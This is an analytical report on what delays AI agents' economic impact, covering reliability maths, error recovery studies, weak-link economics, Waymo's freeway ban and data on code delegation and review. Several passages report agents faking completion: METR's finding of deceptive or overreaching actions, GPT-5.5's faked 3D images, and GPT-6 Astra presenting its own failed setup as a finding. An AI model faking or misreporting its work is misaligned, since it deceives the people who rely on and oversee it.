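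GPT-6 Astra does far better when the answers are easy to check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But when Epoch had GPT-6 Astra run a small pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

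Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, ran Epoch's test on those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard. But Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Progress on a job may therefore have little effect on how people work until the output is good enough to use, and then AI can take over a whole task at once.

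### Why work with a mechanical check comes first

A *verifiable task* is one whose success someone can check quickly and mechanically, and the check acts as a specification. Suppose a shop owner wants a program that sorts customers' addresses by postcode, and she has a list of 500 addresses already in the correct order. Even if she never said where to put addresses without a postcode, the list shows it. An agent can run its program, compare the result with the list, fix any errors and try again without asking her anything. It has no such test for whether a leaflet looks welcoming.

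Because a program can score a maths answer or a piece of code immediately, these checks also help developers train models with reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model for successful attempts. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. It may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

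Recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2. Epoch suggests this may be because developers had not focused their recent training on that kind of test, though it had too little data to be sure. If so, what agents do well depends partly on what developers have chosen to train them to do.

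An automatic check, like a request, can leave out requirements. METR found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it relies on an automatic score. The shop owner's program might put all 500 addresses in order but be too disorganized for another programmer to change later. Agents also sometimes pass a check without doing the task. METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks or to appear to have finished them.

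Developers could get around the lack of mechanical checks by having one AI model judge another's work. The Remote Labor Index used a demanding AI "client" for this, and the Center for AI Safety thinks it helped agents turn extra spending into better results. But AI judges were not good enough to replace the human reviewers. They ranked the agents in roughly the right order, but rated GPT-5.5 almost three times as highly as people did and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its model. A reviewer could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape, and current agents are weak at using the professional software this requires. As agents get better at such work, they should also get better at judging it, so the lack of mechanical checks seems more likely to delay their progress than to limit it permanently.

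### Missing instructions or missing skill?

An agent may fail because its instructions left out something it needed or because it cannot do the work. One way to tell which is to ask whether a competent person would have succeeded with the same instructions. If so, the agent lacks a skill, though longer instructions might help make up for it.

Most failures on the Remote Labor Index seem to be ones that a longer brief would do little to fix. The agents had the client's brief and files, and a professional had produced acceptable work for the same project. According to a reader's comment on Epoch's post, 45.6 per cent of the failures were work below professional standard, and 35.7 per cent were incomplete or malformed. One of Fable 5's better efforts was a ring that looked much more convincing than older models' designs, but the claws holding the stone were crude. A jeweller would not normally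 need to be told to make the claws well. However, the professionals may have been able to ask their clients questions, so missing information could account for some of the difference.

GPT-6 Astra's failed experiment is an even clearer case. A careful researcher would have noticed that more than a fifth of the runs had returned nothing and looked for a fault in the set-up. Epoch could have told the agent to give every run enough room to answer, but only if someone had foreseen that mistake, and the next experiment might go wrong in another way. Writing such warnings one at a time would be like adding rules to MYCIN, the medical program that had no rule for cholera.

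Epoch's design task is harder to classify. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a crowded graph, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. The examples contained what the agent needed to know, but it failed to infer Epoch's preferences from them. An explicit limit on the number of labels might have fixed this graph, and the same rule could be used for every later graph.

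Longer instructions can help an AI agent design evaluations for METR only up to a point. METR's staff can explain what they have found useful before, but describing a good new evaluation completely would amount to designing it themselves. The agent would have to learn the rest as a new researcher does, from the staff's comments on its attempts.

Missing information probably matters most for tasks inside companies. METR points out that most real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with existing code and unwritten knowledge. A skilled new employee lacks all this on the first day and picks it up over the following months. An agent that starts every job without it remains in the position of an employee on the first day, however skilled it becomes, unless it can keep notes from earlier jobs or search the team's records.

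## Do errors set a limit on AI's impact or only delay it?

Even an AI agent that knew a company as well as its longest-serving employee would make mistakes. If it made them often, someone would have to check all its work, so its independent impact would stay small even if it needed little instruction. Errors only delay that impact if their rate keeps falling until people can stop checking, but they limit it if the rate levels off before then.

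### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has to copy 100 invoices into an accounting system and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If a single mistake spoils the job, its chance of success is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent. The table shows how much small gains in accuracy above 99 per cent raise that chance.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
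| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This sum is a common reason for doubting that agents can do long jobs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate *s* is:

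H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a short test, lets the model do jobs ten times as long.

The formula assumes that every step carries the same independent risk and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and his co-workers tested models by giving them a list of words, each with a number, and having them keep a running total as the words came up. Nearly every model got the first step right, but the best of those that answered without reasoning first, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of a correct record after 15 turns. Models became more likely to make mistakes as they went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes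 led them to make more.

This weakness had looked built in, and making the models larger did not fix it, but in 2025 having them reason before answering did. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at four.

### When agents repair their own mistakes

A mistake that the agent notices and fixes does not spoil the job. If it makes an error on 1 per cent of the invoices but repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of the invoices end up wrong, and its chance of getting all 100 right rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Repairing half of the errors would raise it to 61 per cent.

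*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors agents made on websites and in desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them, about half, without help, often within a few steps. One agent, looking for a flight, typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. The share of errors repaired ranged from 33 per cent for GPT-5 on web tasks to 66 per cent for the best model on desktop tasks. The web records had no screenshots, so the researchers may have found some recoveries on web tasks harder to confirm.

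Agents do much worse when nothing on the screen reveals the mistake. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made during ordinary tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, which produced a success message. They restored the situation just after each error and had other models take over. To recover fully, a model had to fix the error, leave everything else intact, finish the task and, in conversations with a customer, admit the mistake. The best model recovered fully 16 per cent of the time unaided and 27 per cent with a repair plan.

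In one group of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the usual success test had left the original error in place, and in some of them a customer had still paid twice. Ordinary success rates can therefore overstate how much of an agent's work is sound. Dokme and colleagues found a working fix for 57 of the 129 errors, showed that 15 were impossible to undo with the tools available, and could not determine whether the rest were fixable. Most of the models they tested were weaker than the leading ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest they tested, fully recovered from 13 of the 18 telephone and banking errors that had a known fix, but only when it had the repair plan.

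*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a similar weakness in long jobs that involve several programs. Runs typically failed because of a bad early decision that produced no warning and became apparent only much later. When the models resumed their own failed runs, GPT-5.5 rescued 22 per cent of them and Claude Opus 4.8 rescued 24 per cent.

These low figures are consistent with the finding that agents repair about half of their errors. Duan and colleagues counted every slip, including those that a website rejects at once, while the other two studies concentrated on errors that had done lasting damage. Agents seem fairly good at fixing visible mistakes but poor at finding silent ones, which have more time to spread during a long job.

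Developers can probably improve how well models recover from errors, because recovery seems to be a separate skill. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports that training one model on more examples of successful work raised its success rate from 9.2 to 13.8 per cent but left its recovery rate at 0.35 per cent. Training on examples of recovery worked much better. It made a model that normally completed 24.5 per cent of tasks better at rescuing Kimi-K3's failed runs than Kimi-K3 itself, which normally completed 66.9 per cent.

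A system can also use voting to stop errors before they take effect. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system treated each move as a separate question and collected answers from a language model until one led by a set number of votes, discarding any answer whose form looked suspicious. It completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models.

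In the simplest case, where the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the wrong one wins is:

1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ)

Here *p* is the chance that any one answer is right and *k* is the lead required. If *p* is 99 per cent and *k* is three votes, a wrong move gets through about once in a million moves, so about a third of attempts at the whole puzzle succeed. Increasing the lead by just one vote, to four, raises the success rate to 99 per cent.

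Someone had already divided the puzzle into tiny steps, and on each one the model gave the right answer more often than any wrong one. Real work rarely comes in this form. Voting doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake, and Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that an agent that fails a task will probably fail it again.

### How long greater reliability would take

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out a way to estimate how long it will take for AI agents to reach a required level of reliability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did. The model assumes that an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need. Each agent therefore has a half-life, as radioactive atoms do, equal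 to its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task it has an even chance of completing. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task.

If an agent completes tasks of length *T* half of the time, it has a success rate of *p* on tasks of length T × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5). For a 99 per cent success rate, that length is about one sixty-ninth of *T*. An agent that completes a 40-hour week's work half of the time would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

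The next table shows how long the more reliable horizon would take to reach the current length of the 50 per cent horizon. It uses both the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's latest results and a much slower one of a year.

| Success rate required | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At a year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 6 months | 1.6 years |
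| 90% | 1/7 | 2.7 | 10 months | 2.7 years |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 22 months | 6.1 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 34 months | 9.4 years |

Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes another 3.3 doublings, or one more year at the fast rate and more than three at the slow one. On these assumptions, unreliability only delays AI's impact. The delay is short for work that can tolerate one failure in a hundred and long for work that can tolerate only one in a million.

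### How well the assumptions hold up

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of constant risk by fitting METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t ÷ λ)ᵏ)

S is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, λ sets how long the tasks can be, and *k* sets how the risk of failure changes during the task. If *k* is 1, the risk is constant and the agent has a half-life. If *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. People who get through the beginning of a task seldom fail late in it.

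Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A risk of failure that falls during a task makes the wait for reliability longer. If most failures come early, short tasks fail more often than the half-life rule predicts. With a *k* of 0.6, the agent that can finish a week's work half of the time is 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about two minutes. Becoming that reliable over a week would take ten doublings, or about three years at the fast rate and ten years at the slow one.

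METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it can put the 99 per cent horizon 20 times higher. At the fast rate, that difference amounts to 16 months. The 22 months in the table are therefore one estimate in a wide range, and the evidence suggests the wait is more likely to be longer.

Neither curve necessarily shows what happens during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that each point on the curve comes from different tasks. If some tasks are risky throughout and others are safe throughout, agents fail the risky ones early, and the average risk appears to fall even though the risk within each task is constant.

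Zhao gave models chains of simple sums in which the first 24 steps were identical and only the total length varied. The small model Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when 24 more steps followed. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the request. When the model received the second half as a new task, with the correct starting value, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. People could similarly split a real agent's long job into parts and check the result of each, though the checking takes time.

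The waiting times also assume that horizons at every success rate grow equally fast. In METR's first results, the 50 and 80 per cent horizons both doubled about every seven months. But Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose a lot. To measure reliability, they ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

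Part of this result comes from how they define reliability. Their consistency score is (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1, and if it improves to succeed four times out of five, its score drops to 0.36. The consistency score can therefore stay flat even when errors fall substantially.

Rabanser and colleagues found that users still can't count on an agent to repeat what it did before. Users also can't safely check only the answers the agent is unsure of. Recent models were better at estimating how often they are right overall, but on GAIA, a test of general assistance, they were no better than earlier models at telling which of their answers were wrong. Many also did worse when a request was reworded, although most coped well when a tool broke. The researchers conclude that an agent which succeeds 90 per cent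 of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but should not work alone.

### An error rate that stops falling

All these waiting times depend on errors continuing to become rarer. Suppose that 2 per cent of an agent's jobs turn on a fact that it cannot find anywhere, such as something two managers agreed on the phone. Its success rate is then:

0.98 × 0.5^(t ÷ T)

The result never exceeds 98 per cent, however large *T* becomes, so no number of doublings would make the agent 99 per cent reliable. This limits the agent only when it works without help, because it could still ask one of the managers.

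Agents might also have a low rate of random failure that never goes away, even on trivial tasks, and nobody can rule this out yet. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's set has 228. A failure rate that low would not matter for drafting reports, but a bank that makes millions of payments a day would notice it within minutes.

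### When one task holds up the rest

A perfectly reliable AI could still have a limited effect if the work it does is useless without other work that it cannot do. Economists study this with a simple model of two tasks. Imagine a planning office that produces building permits by drafting documents (A) and inspecting sites (B), and gives both equal weight:

Y = (½A⁻¹ + ½B⁻¹)⁻¹

Y is the number of permits, and the exponent of −1 means that extra drafting is a poor substitute for inspections. If A and B both start at 1, so does Y. If AI doubles the drafting, Y rises to 1.33. Ten times as much drafting raises Y to 1.82, and an unlimited amount raises it only to 2. Software makes up roughly 2 per cent of the American economy, and unlimited automation of a task with that weight would raise output by about 2 per cent.

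The cap on output depends largely on two of the model's assumptions. The first is that the people who used to draft documents take up no other work. If they made up half the staff and all became inspectors, B would double as well, and output would be four times what it was at the start. The second is the value of the exponent. If it is zero or above, output grows without limit as A grows. In the equation that Autor, Levy and Murnane used for routine and nonroutine work, for example, every quadrupling of the routine work doubles output. Output is therefore capped only if the remaining task is essential and nothing else can substitute for it.

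Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls such tasks weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers can invert a matrix, a standard operation on a table of numbers, almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. According to Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two. In his account, weak links delay the large gains, because growth would take off only after machines had taken over the vast majority of them. He adds that weak links might bring some dangers forward, because an attacker has to break only one, such as the financial system.

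Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to American history. In any given task, machine productivity grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, so the benefit of automation came mainly from moving tasks to the faster-improving machines. A Markus' Academy summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to automation.

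The economists' predictions for AI vary enormously with the speed of automation they assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes results in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor himself expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. The two sides disagree mostly about how soon the last tasks will be automated, and the model cannot settle this because the pace of automation is largely an assumption the economists put into it.

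In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a related theory that connects weak links directly to errors. His O-ring theory describes production in which one bad part ruins the whole product, and is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The quality of the parts multiplies, as in the invoice example, so ten tasks each done at 99 per cent quality give a result of about 90 per cent, and ten at 90 per cent give about 35 per cent.

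*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) examines how the order of tasks in a job affects the gains from AI. Each time work passes between an AI and a person, someone has to spend time handing it over. If AI can do three steps in a row, a person might need to look only at the last result, but if those steps are scattered through the job, there is a handover around each one. The gains therefore depend on whether the steps AI can do are next to each other as well as on how many there are, and they should grow as AI becomes reliable enough for longer chains. The paper also describes a version by Gans and Goldfarb in which people spend the time they save on their remaining tasks, and automation arrives in jumps.

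Whether some tasks can never be automated is a separate question. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work, which has often been harder for machines than abstract reasoning. If computing power is limited, people may keep some jobs because automating them costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, people keep those jobs only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. The paper assumes that such tasks exist without trying to show it. Site inspections seem expensive to automate today rather than impossible.

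### What driverless cars show about rare errors

Driverless cars have arrived later than their developers forecast. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to ride in them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk of Tesla promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 and took several more years to reach other large cities. The cars could handle ordinary traffic long before that, but their developers also had to deal with a great many rare situations.

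Waymo now operates in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company has found in its own analyses that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A prediction in 2018 that rare errors would permanently keep driverless cars off the roads would have been wrong.

Yet rare errors still restrict Waymo's cars. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department said cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the closure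 and the cars hit nothing.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The California ban will last until Waymo fixes the problem (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

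A closure like this is a good example of brittleness, because a freeway lane is open to traffic most of the time and full of workers for only a few nights. A good average safety record offers little reassurance here, since a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone does not add to the count of injury crashes. Cars with the same software are also likely to repeat the same mistake, as three of them did on Highway 101, whereas one human driver's carelessness is little evidence of how the next will drive. A regulator therefore has reason to react more strongly to a strange error by a machine than to an ordinary one by a person.

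The ban covers only the kind of road where the errors happened, and Waymo's cars still drive themselves through city streets. In this case, the remaining errors have reduced the technology's independent impact but haven't prevented it. Firms similarly let agents do some things without approval but not others.

### What rival forecasters agree on

Two groups of writers with very different views of AI's long-term future agree that such errors will probably last for some years. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects changes as gradual as those that followed electricity. In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They write that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could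 not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

They mean errors that a travel agent would not make, such as booking London by accident, or getting lost on the airline's site and then lying about having bought the ticket. Choosing an inconvenient time doesn't count, since a travel agent might do that too. The group's main reason is the long tail of unusual errors, which can make a system that is good on average do worse in its worst moments than any person would. They expect AI to be useful wherever someone can reasonably check its work, but think it may still be unfit in 2029 for settings that need very high assurance.

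This conflicts with METR's results less than it seems to. Suppose booking a flight takes a person 15 minutes. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of a working week would fail about once in 230 bookings if its risk of failure stays constant during a task, and about once in 30 if *k* is 0.6. A travel agency with either record would lose its customers. METR's tasks are also tidier than booking on an airline's website, so the real failure rate could well be higher.

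*AI 2027* says in a footnote that these flaws will plausibly be fixed within five years and probably within ten. Kapoor and Narayanan think it will take much longer, though they don't call the flaws permanent either. They believe that the most capable systems will have to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast they can improve. Driverless cars have followed that pattern so far, because each new kind of road has brought unexpected problems. But a software agent can practise on thousands of simulated websites at once without endangering anyone, so its errors may become rare much sooner, at least in work where a simulation is close enough to the real thing.

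## How much work is being handed over, and what holds back the rest?

An AI agent has no effect on the economy until somebody gives it work, however reliable it becomes. The spread of a technology through organisations and daily life, called *diffusion*, has often taken much longer than its invention. If firms are slow to hand work over, AI's independent impact will stay small for a while, even if it doesn't need detailed instructions.

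### Why adoption might take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish *invention*, the development of new methods such as large language models, from *innovation*, which turns those methods into products, and *adoption*, the decision to use them. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit and that AI changes society only when people adopt it. They expect transformative effects to take decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not to predict that the eventual effects will be small.

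*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, uses the electrification of factories as an analogy. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big savings came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work to suit.

Safety is another reason for delay. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, because simple models are easier to inspect. The company Epic built a more complex tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

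Most of these limits lie outside the AI rather than in a weakness such as its need for detailed instructions. In a September 2025 guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. If they are right, even a model that understood every request perfectly would spread slowly.

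Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the three call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will set the pace. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

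The restatement puts more emphasis on removing the obstacles. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and his co-authors think the next step is to ask whether drug testing could be faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations. So they treat the slow pace of institutions as a delay that people can partly reduce, rather than a fixed limit.

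### Could AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious institutions, when the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its systems and train its doctors, but a doctor who wants a second opinion just types a question into ChatGPT. The paper cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. It argues that because AI resembles a human assistant, people can fit it into their existing work, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

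They also care less about the average firm, because the adopters who matter most in their scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The usual reasons for delay apply least to AI companies, which face little regulation and already know how to use their own models.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't show how many use it, for how long or for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year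 before. The 2024 figure is so far below 76 per cent that the two surveys must have used different questions or reached very different doctors.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for what the models still can't do. He argues that if AI were really like a skilled person, firms would adopt it faster than they hire people. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and a firm happy with one copy could start another without the risk of a bad hire. Patel borrows a comparison from the writer Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants quickly find a place in a new economy without waiting for it to reorganise around them.

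Patel thinks the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argues that nobody will build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, whereas a human assistant learns each from a few corrections.

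This is close to the argument about instructions, because whatever the assistant picks up without a training programme, a person would otherwise have to tell the machine. If Patel is right, AI that learned from a firm's records and from being corrected would spread quickly. But an immigrant needs more than skill. For example, a foreign surgeon usually has to requalify before she can operate, however good she is.

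Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that AI adoption was fast but not infinitely fast. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but he said the company still had to do a lot of selling before a customer adopted its models.

Another critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts much of what they say about diffusion but denies that it makes AI normal. It argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. That is fair, but AI's effect in any given year depends on both.

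### Asking a chatbot and delegating to an agent

People on both sides often cite figures for AI use, which includes any question to a chatbot. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a treatment and then decides for herself counts as a user, but the AI affects the patient only through her decision. Figures on delegation, where the AI does the work itself, are a better measure of its independent impact.

Many people can use AI without handing it much of their work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that such a survey leaves out AI built into companies' own software and probably misses the heaviest users. The figures are also more than two years old. In a 2026 survey of programmers by the website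 Stack Overflow, more than 70 per cent said they used AI every day.

Programming also provides the best evidence on delegation, because software projects record every change. A programmer usually submits changes as a *pull request*, a batch of proposed edits that a colleague can review before it becomes part of the program. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period it covers, 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. The true share is probably higher, since some AI-written code leaves no trace.

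Anthropic has handed over far more. It reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. But writing code is only part of its research. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work. The estimate is much less reliable than a count of code because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

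The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them fits the company's account that its engineers now write less code line by line and spend more time directing and reviewing. Anthropic makes the model and has a strong incentive to use it, so its figures show how far delegation can go in a willing organisation rather than how far it has gone in a typical one.

### A company that told its programmers to double their output

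In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Conditions were unusually favourable for AI, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and much of its code was fairly new.

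It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use the tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started and reached roughly 1.5 times its old level as use accumulated. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so the records can't show whether AI caused it. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. However, productive developers may simply find more uses for the tools.

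When a company sets a target, people may meet it without producing more. Developers could have done this by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues could not measure how useful the extra code was.

AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022. In older projects the estimated gain was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from no effect. One possible explanation is that older programs depend on decisions that their maintainers remember but nobody wrote down, so the AI lacks instructions it needs. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the code's age.

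The company's human reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the company's review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

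By the end, nearly a third of pull requests had no human reviewer other than the author, and reviewers approved many of the rest without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise. This is some evidence that quality did not collapse, but this measure would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain in two years.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds something similar in public projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no signs of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, so a small number of prolific contributors must account for it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, called "fleet operators" in the study, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024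 to below 30 per cent.

These figures cast some doubt on the claim that people stay involved in every task an AI does. At this company they were supposed to, but there was so much work that they stopped. A consultant who specifies and checks every report can raise her output only so far, and the company got past a similar limit by checking less.

### More code, but not much more software

Doubling the number of pull requests doesn't double the amount of useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 almost any current comparison group would have included people using AI privately.

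The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a developer types, later agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and the newest agents work on a task alone. The table shows how much output rose at each stage of production for developers who had adopted all three.

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
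| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 times |

A 180 per cent increase in commits led to only a 30 per cent increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, since somebody still has to review the code, combine it with everyone else's and decide whether the product is ready.

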